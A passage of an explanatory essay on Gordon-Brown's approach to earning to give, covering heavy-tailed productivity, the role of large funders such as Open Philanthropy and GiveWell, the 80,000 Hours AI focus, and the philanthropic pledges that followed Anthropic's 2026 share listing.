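where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and 2.326 is the point that only 1% of a standard bell curve exceeds. Counting people by their output instead of one by one shifts the bell curve to the right by σ, so a larger part of it lies beyond that point.

The top 1% produce about 1.3% of the total when σ is 0.1, about 9% when σ is 1, and about 37% when σ is 2. All three distributions are heavy-tailed in the mathematical sense. Gordon-Brown got almost the same answers for the first two by simulating 10,000 values. He also took a normal distribution, which is thin-tailed, and cut off its negative half. The top 1% then held about 3.5%, so a thin-tailed distribution can be more concentrated than a heavy-tailed one.

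Todd had commented under the post that heavy-tailed results can arise when performance is the product of two normally distributed factors, such as intelligence and effort. Gordon-Brown tried this with two factors, each with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, like IQ scores, and found that the top 1% accounted for only 1.6% of the total. He kept seeing people reason that performance is the product of several factors, so it must be heavy-tailed, so attracting the top 1% must be very important. The last step doesn't follow unless they also know σ.

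The same formula can help estimate what a hire is worth. Suppose 100 people apply, their output is log-normal and the employer can rank them perfectly. The best applicant will typically produce about 1.4 times as much as the second best if σ is 1, but only about 4% more if σ is 0.1. The recruiter at the Centre for Effective Altruism guessed that the best would be twice as good as the second best, which would require a σ of almost 2. That is possible in some fields, but an employer would need evidence that it is true of its own.

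Max Daniel agreed with the mathematics and said he had revised the summary partly to stop readers treating "heavy-tailed" as a yes-or-no property. He still found the term useful, just as people find it useful to talk of exponential growth even though an exponential curve can look almost straight over a short period. Gordon-Brown replied that writers should judge a term by what it makes readers imagine, and that this one was leading people to bad conclusions. They largely agreed on the practical advice to ask what share of output the top 1% produce. In the data Daniel and Todd had gathered, that share ranged from about 3% for jobs such as cook and mail carrier to over 80%.

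A few top hires may well matter enormously in some kinds of work. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021) advises people in fields such as scientific research that moving from the 80th to the 90th or 95th percentile could multiply their expected output several times. If output is log-normal, moving from the 80th to the 95th percentile multiplies it by about 2.2 when σ is 1, but by only 1.08 when σ is 0.1. Tripling it requires a σ of nearly 1.4, which means the top 1% produce about 17% of total output. The advice is sound for fields that unequal, but it also tells readers who are unsure to guess that the tail is heavy, which encourages the mistake Gordon-Brown was complaining about.

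Unequal results also don't prove that people differ as much in ability. One commenter suggested that a bestselling author may be only slightly better than other authors, in a market where the winner takes most of the sales. Another asked whether a scientist with 1,000 times as many citations deserves 1,000 times the funding, since the next-best scientist's work may be almost as useful. Todd replied that luck and winner-takes-most markets are only some of the causes of unequal results.

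An employer must also spot the best people in advance. Some evidence suggests this is possible, at least for inventions. A Canadian programme rates inventors' ideas, and 55% of the ideas with its highest rating went on to commercial success, compared with none of the ideas with its lowest. But this shows only that experts can tell very good ideas from very bad ones, which is easier than choosing between a charity's top two applicants.

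### Who should start by earning to give

In the *AMA*, Joel Tan asked whether the median effective altruist should consider some earning to give early in their career, or at least a job outside the movement while giving significantly. Tan noted that there were more applicants than jobs, so many would not get one, and those who did might add little over the next-best candidate. Gordon-Brown took up the stronger question of whether, as of 2024, such a person *should* do this rather than only consider it, and said the answer depends on who counts as an effective altruist.

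He leaned strongly towards thinking that the median person who fills in the movement's survey should try earning to give. He admitted that he was influenced by his wife's attempt to find an "impactful" job straight after university. He had seen many others try the same thing, and most of them left the movement without writing about it. He leaned towards no for the median student or early-career attendee at EA Global, the movement's main conference, but with much less confidence, and guessed that about 35% of that group should try earning to give. The conference selects roughly for people with the skills to contribute directly to important causes, so more of them have a good chance of getting such a job and doing it well.

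In his 2021 article for 80,000 Hours, Todd estimated from a quick count of its job board that about 240 suitable roles appeared each year, while perhaps 1,000 early-career members of the movement were looking for one. He still encouraged many of them to try, because he thought the roles were very valuable and that many people underrated themselves, but he told everyone to have a backup plan.

Gordon-Brown had no clear view about readers of the Forum, who fall somewhere between the two groups. He said his understanding of his own strengths had changed a great deal since he graduated, so he thought committing to a path too early was unlikely to work. Young people can make up for this by relying on older people's judgement. They can take advice from careers advisers, conference staff and others they meet in the movement, or apply for ordinary jobs and see who will hire them.

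He trusts the second method more because a firm that hires the wrong person bears the consequences, whereas an adviser who is wrong does not. He says he only really understood how expensive a bad hire is when he became a manager. He advised people to look for confirmation from someone with something to lose before making a life-altering decision. This is a sensible check on whether a person is good at a job, but not on whether the job is worth doing, since a trading firm may hire someone who would do more good elsewhere. An offer from a charity that has to pay the salary is better evidence for direct work than encouragement at a conference.

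Tan agreed that repeated rejection was driving people away. He added that people who give careers advice at effective altruist organisations have got jobs there themselves, so they may underestimate how hard it is. He was less sure than Gordon-Brown that conference attendees should usually go straight into direct work, because they still lack experience. He worried that some were taking jobs that sounded impactful but taught them little, which would hurt their later usefulness and their finances. At a conference in Singapore the weekend before, he had told a mostly early-career audience to try for a job in the movement but treat giving from an ordinary job as a serious plan B. He thought this mattered most for people in low- and middle-income countries, who often cannot move to Britain or the United States, where many of the jobs are.

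## How large funders changed the value of his money

Gordon-Brown recalls that he and his wife supplied more than 15% of 80,000 Hours' budget in 2014. Within ten years, three large funders were providing most of the money for community building, and a gift of the same size made far less difference. How much less depends on how a large funder responds when someone else pays for part of its work.

### What a small gift adds

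Suppose a large funder pays for every project that does enough good per pound to meet its standard. If a small donor gives £1,000 to one of those projects, the funder can give it £1,000 less. The project's budget then stays the same, and the donor has in effect given the funder £1,000 to spend on its next-best option.

In 2021 a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that such a gift might achieve almost nothing. The critic was replying to Benjamin Todd, who had encouraged small donors to keep giving, and asked why they should think a project was good if Open Philanthropy wasn't funding it, or add money if it was. The movement's funders were spending only about 1% of their money each year. A funder spending that slowly may not look for another project because someone has saved it £1,000. It may just keep the money, in which case the donation has in effect gone to Dustin Moskovitz,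 the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supplies Good Ventures.

Donors can't always find out each other's plans by asking. If two donors would each fill a charity's funding gap, the one who learns the other's plan can give elsewhere, so both have a reason to be secretive. Gordon-Brown said in the *AMA* that he and his wife had the same problem when they each controlled half their budget. They quickly noticed that either could game the arrangement by predicting what the other would fund, and they now mostly discuss and agree on their gifts.

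Todd replied that extra money does less good as the total grows, but still does some. He illustrated this with invented numbers for work on catastrophic risks, in which the first $1bn does 1,000 units of good per dollar, the next $10bn does 100 and the next $100bn does 10. Donors with $10bn between them average 190 units per dollar, but their last dollar does only 100. If small donors add $1m, that money does 100 units per dollar. If a second billionaire adds $10bn instead, most of it goes to the 10-unit projects, so it averages only 19 units per dollar.

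Todd also argued that if small donors' gifts lead a large funder to spend less now, the small donors' money still pays for extra work later. For example, a funder with $10bn to give over ten years might plan on $1bn a year. If small donors give $1bn in the first year, the funder can cut its own giving to $100m that year and give $1.1bn in each of the other nine.

Todd's argument works if the funder eventually spends everything. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, have said they want to give their money away within their lifetimes, which supports it. The delay still matters to anyone who thinks the next few years are unusually important, as another commenter pointed out about AI.

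The critic's argument was never very strong for the half of Gordon-Brown's giving that went to global poverty. Todd estimated that an extra donation through GiveWell did about seven times as much good as giving cash to poor households, or saved one child's life for $4,500. He also estimated that lifting everyone above the extreme poverty line would cost about $100bn a year, so even Moskovitz could not fund all the good options. The argument was stronger against gifts for community building, where there was less to fund and Open Philanthropy paid for much of it.

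### His gifts as the money grew

Before 2016, hardly any institution funded community building. In the *AMA*, Gordon-Brown said that his best gifts in expectation were probably two from that period, the 2014 gift to 80,000 Hours and a 2015 gift to Charity Science, which later evolved into Ambitious Impact. He thinks the Charity Science gift was also more than 15% of the recipient's budget.

He kept hearing from the movement's leaders that talent was the constraint, and this began to affect what he did with his income. He knew he would not feel comfortable taking a pay cut of well over 50% without a large reserve, so he started saving harder. His burnout in 2018 and his growing family were further reasons to save. Some money that might have gone to charity therefore went into savings that would let him take direct work, and he stayed in finance. The reserve may still have been worth having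 because it gave him a choice, but charities went without the money in the meantime.

In a 2021 article for 80,000 Hours, Todd estimated that the movement had $46bn committed, up from about $10bn in 2015, and that donors were giving away about $420m a year. He used rounded figures to illustrate the overhang. In 2015, $10bn could produce $200m a year indefinitely, and employing 30% of the movement's 2,500 members at $100,000 each would cost $75m, leaving $125m. In 2021, $50bn could produce $1bn a year, and employing 30% of 7,500 members at the same salary would cost $225m, leaving $775m.

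Todd called these estimates very rough and said the overhang was less obvious in global health. He also warned that much of the wealth was volatile. Moskovitz's fortune and the founders' stakes in FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, made up about $39bn of the total. Todd thought FTX could easily lose 80% of its value in a crash. The exchange collapsed in November 2022.

Gordon-Brown gave most of what he has ever given to Giving What We Can around 2021, when it was restarting after a quiet period. This was a reasonable choice even in a rich movement, because encouraging other people to donate attracted little funding. CEARCH, a research group that also advises donors, later found that only $13m of $419m in "meta" grants from 2021 to 2023 went to promoting effective giving. (Meta work helps the movement do good indirectly, such as through recruitment or research into priorities.)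 CEARCH thought that Giving What We Can raised more than it spent, but acknowledged concerns that the organisation's own estimate was too optimistic.

Meta funding rose from $109m in 2021 to $193m in 2022, then fell to $117m in 2023. Open Philanthropy gave $299m of the three-year total, so its decisions largely explain both the rise and the fall. CEARCH left out FTX because its grants were being clawed back in the bankruptcy and so had worked more like loans. Excluding FTX makes the drop look smaller than it felt to organisations that had been counting on its money.

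Still, 2023 was a slightly better year than 2021 on these figures, so the shortages in 2023 were probably due in large part to organisations having expanded or planned to expand. Gordon-Brown wrote in November 2023 that many things he thought deserved full funding did not have it, "in a way that was briefly less obvious in 2022". He wanted to move back from saving towards donating. His gifts to community building have averaged about £68,000 ($86,000) a year, less than a thousandth of what the field received in 2023. Even in a lean year, his giving mattered far less to the field's total than it had to 80,000 Hours in 2014.

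Who Gordon-Brown gives to has changed more than his belief that money is useful. He doesn't say in either the 2023 post or the *AMA* that extra donations had stopped doing good. He says he held money back around 2021 because other people's attitudes had sapped his motivation, and part of his saving was insurance in case he left finance. But he thinks a donated pound used to do more good. In the *AMA* he called 2024 a "relatively abundant period" and said money had been much more of a problem for charities ten years earlier.

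### Why 80,000 Hours left his shortlist

Large funders were only part of the reason he stopped supporting 80,000 Hours. He explained the rest in a 2024 comment under the report by CEARCH, which had interviewed him. He read the report as describing an organisation that spent a huge amount without clearly doing any good at the margin, and said this was fairly close to his own view.

Gordon-Brown accepted that 80,000 Hours had enormous influence on the movement, but he doubted that it was good, because the organisation ranks AI well above other causes and so draws people away from work that anyone who disagrees with that ranking would think better. He had friends who had left very promising careers for this reason. He also mentioned that some people criticise 80,000 Hours for sending many people into jobs making AI more capable, but said this was not his own complaint.

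He illustrated his view with two invented people. Alice reads a book about effective altruism and decides to donate part of her income. Later 80,000 Hours persuades her that her career matters much more, but she can't get any of the jobs it recommends. She ends up neither donating nor doing direct work, and feels a bit useless. Bob is already doing good work on a cause that many in the movement consider a top priority. He defers to the apparent consensus and moves into AI, where he is a slightly worse fit. The new job is well paid and interesting, so he has little reason to reconsider, though he admits it's not clear how his work makes anything better.

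Gordon-Brown had met far more people like Alice and Bob in recent years than when he was a donor. He accepted that his social circle might be unrepresentative and said that those who rarely meet such people can always fund the organisation themselves.

Bob's case also shows a limit to an argument that Gordon-Brown, as AGB, had made for spending on recruitment. The argument compares a year of work on one cause with a year of recruiting, which brings in two years of work by other people. Suppose you later discover a cause that is ten times better, but only a quarter of your recruits follow you to it. Their six months of work on the new cause are worth five years on the old one, so recruiting did five times as much good as direct work, rather than the twice as much you had expected. This only holds if the new cause really is better. If recruits move to a worse one, as Gordon-Brown thinks Bob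 did, persuading them to move does harm.

An 80,000 Hours employee replied that it was reasonable to disagree with the organisation about AI, and that the organisation might also be encouraging some people to give up too much personal fit. Gordon-Brown answered that 80,000 Hours could not really call itself neutral between causes. If a staff member lost confidence in the AI focus, he would expect that person to leave rather than the organisation to change. The employee said 80,000 Hours did revise its rankings and was working through some changes, but agreed that it was a good question whether it could make a change that large.

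Another commenter offered data from the movement's 2022 survey. Among people who had first heard of effective altruism through 80,000 Hours, 28.6% gave global poverty the highest possible rating, compared with 28.7% of all respondents. 80,000 Hours was also the second-largest source of people who gave global poverty that rating, after personal contacts. This is good evidence that the organisation doesn't recruit only people who care about AI. It is weaker evidence against the complaint about Alice and Bob, because the data don't show whether people stopped donating or left useful jobs, and anyone who gave up on the movement is unlikely to have filled in the survey.

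Gordon-Brown's comment is about careers, and neither the 2023 post nor the *AMA* estimates what an extra donation to AI safety would achieve. In 2021, Todd expected the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on AI and other catastrophic risks, to be perhaps 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as a global health fund, mainly because the problems are bigger and more neglected. His critic replied that effective altruist funders don't neglect these problems, even though most of the world does, so the size of the problem doesn't tell a donor how much an extra dollar will achieve.

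### Institutions, individuals and risky projects

The same critic suggested that small donors look for opportunities large funders miss. A foundation may spend more assessing a $500 grant than the grant is worth. It also can't know every promising person, and a small donor might know one well.

In the *AMA*, Gordon-Brown called the movement's habit of giving promising individuals one-off grants "pretty dysfunctional". He said funders spend a lot of time on each application, and recipients get less security than even an ordinary contractor. He wasn't convinced that the results justified this. He also said that larger businesses tend to be more productive because they can spread fixed costs and let people specialise, and that every effective altruist organisation is still small by business standards.

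The comparison with business is only suggestive. Productive firms tend to grow because customers choose them, so their size may partly result from their productivity, whereas a charity can grow by pleasing a single large funder. But his point about insecurity doesn't depend on this comparison.

He makes exceptions when he is much closer to an opportunity than other funders are, and he thinks Ambitious Impact reduces the problems of funding tiny organisations about as well as anyone can. He also pointed out that 80,000 Hours was more like a fast-growing start-up when he supported it. By his own account, his best gifts went to small organisations before large funders took much interest, which is close to what the critic recommended.

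He supports risky new charities whose founders will close them if they fail, which fits this pattern. A small donor can pay for the trial and leave the expansion to a richer funder. Writing as AGB, he said that he hoped other donors would take such risks too, and that it would be "a serious failure of the funding landscape" if they would not.

### Giving now or later

A donor who expects better opportunities in future could invest the money and give it later. Gordon-Brown's first objection to this is that his own values might drift. A reader of the *AMA* suggested a donor-advised fund, an account that holds money for charity and would not let him take it back. But his views about which charities to support could still get worse.

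Every so often, he looks back at his donations from five to ten years earlier and asks whether he would rather have invested the money and given it now. He has never come close to saying yes, even though the stock market has been very strong. If shares return 7% a year after inflation, £10,000 becomes almost £20,000 in ten years, so giving straight away is better if a pound does more than twice as much good at the start as it would ten years later. It is easy to believe that his money did so for an organisation that nearly depended on him.

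But the movement became much richer during this period, and the test would give a different result if money became scarcer. He said he didn't know whether he would feel the same in 2034 about gifts made in 2024. That would depend mostly on what Good Ventures did with its money and how well effective altruism attracted other donors.

One reason to expect more money, according to a commenter in the 2021 debate, was that the median member of the movement was 27, and people usually earn most after 40 and are richest after 60. The commenter credited Gordon-Brown with the idea.

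### New money in 2025 and 2026

When Gordon-Brown gave that answer in December 2024, the outlook for large donors was not especially good. Earlier that year, Good Ventures had said it would leave several areas that made up less than 5% of its annual grants and had no plans to enter new ones, though it still expected its total giving to rise. Moskovitz wrote that he had felt more large donors were coming when FTX appeared, but no longer did.

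Both factors Gordon-Brown named have since moved towards more money. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that the organisation, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave more than $1bn in 2025, over 50% more than the year before and the most in its history. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, wrote that over $200m of this came from donors other than Good Ventures, more than double the 2024 figure. Good Ventures still supplied most of the money, so the movement remains exposed to one couple's decisions.

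Funding for global health has jumped similarly. GiveWell committed $418m in grants in 2025 and over $400m in the first half of 2026, according to *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). It expected its 2026 total to approach or pass $1bn. The commitment in the title came from Coefficient Giving, which conceded that extra money given through GiveWell would now do less good than in the previous couple of years.

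This is the effect Todd described, and it is large enough to matter to Gordon-Brown, who gives through GiveWell. In late 2025 GiveWell was funding programmes that did at least eight times as much good per dollar as its benchmark. If new money lowered that minimum to six times, for example, each pound he gave would do a quarter less good. That loss would matter, but it wouldn't be a reason to stop giving.

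A much larger sum may come from Anthropic, an AI company that listed its shares in November 2026. Its seven founders have each pledged 80% of their equity to philanthropy. But Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reported that the pledges are voluntary and revocable, according to the company's filing. The founders have not settled when they will give or to whom. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, described how little had reached charities shortly after the listing.

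| Source | Approximate value | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | $112bn at the offer price | Not binding, and the founders cannot sell most of their shares for up to a year |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74bn | The company has put in the shares but given no timetable for grants |
| Employees' pledges | $23bn | Most staff face a sales ban of up to 180 days |
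| Company match for employees' pledges | $53bn | Anthropic pays it in shares, so its value moves with the price |
| Gift to the San Francisco Foundation | $50m | The first $500,000 has gone to four local causes |

The founders could give away nearly all their shares without losing control of the company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, described five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale. The founders together hold 50.1% of the vote on most matters through a special share. Sataua noted that each founder can keep a say in how that vote is cast while holding just 2% of their original stake. This removes one reason to delay giving, but the founders may still not give, or may give to causes that Gordon-Brown doesn't support.

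Charities are not relying on quick money either. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027 and that their priorities are still unclear. The money is also as volatile as Todd's 2021 total was. The estimated value of everything in the table except the founders' pledges and the San Francisco gift fell from $156bn to $144bn in the first three days of trading.

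Even a small part of the founders' pledge could change what other donations achieve. About 9% of it would be $10bn. In Todd's example, the second billionaire adds that amount, and the good done by the last dollar falls from 100 units to 10. His numbers are invented and real projects would not divide so neatly, but even half that fall would matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to earn to give.

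It would also strengthen the case for giving before the money arrives. Jeff Kaufman has made this argument about a $100,000 gift that he thought would add 9% to funding in one year but only 1% in the next. He wished he had given more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began to fund it, as Gordon-Brown could in 2014. An established trader can act on this by donating more now, but a student who enters finance in 2026 would make most of their donations in the 2030s, long after the founders become free to sell.
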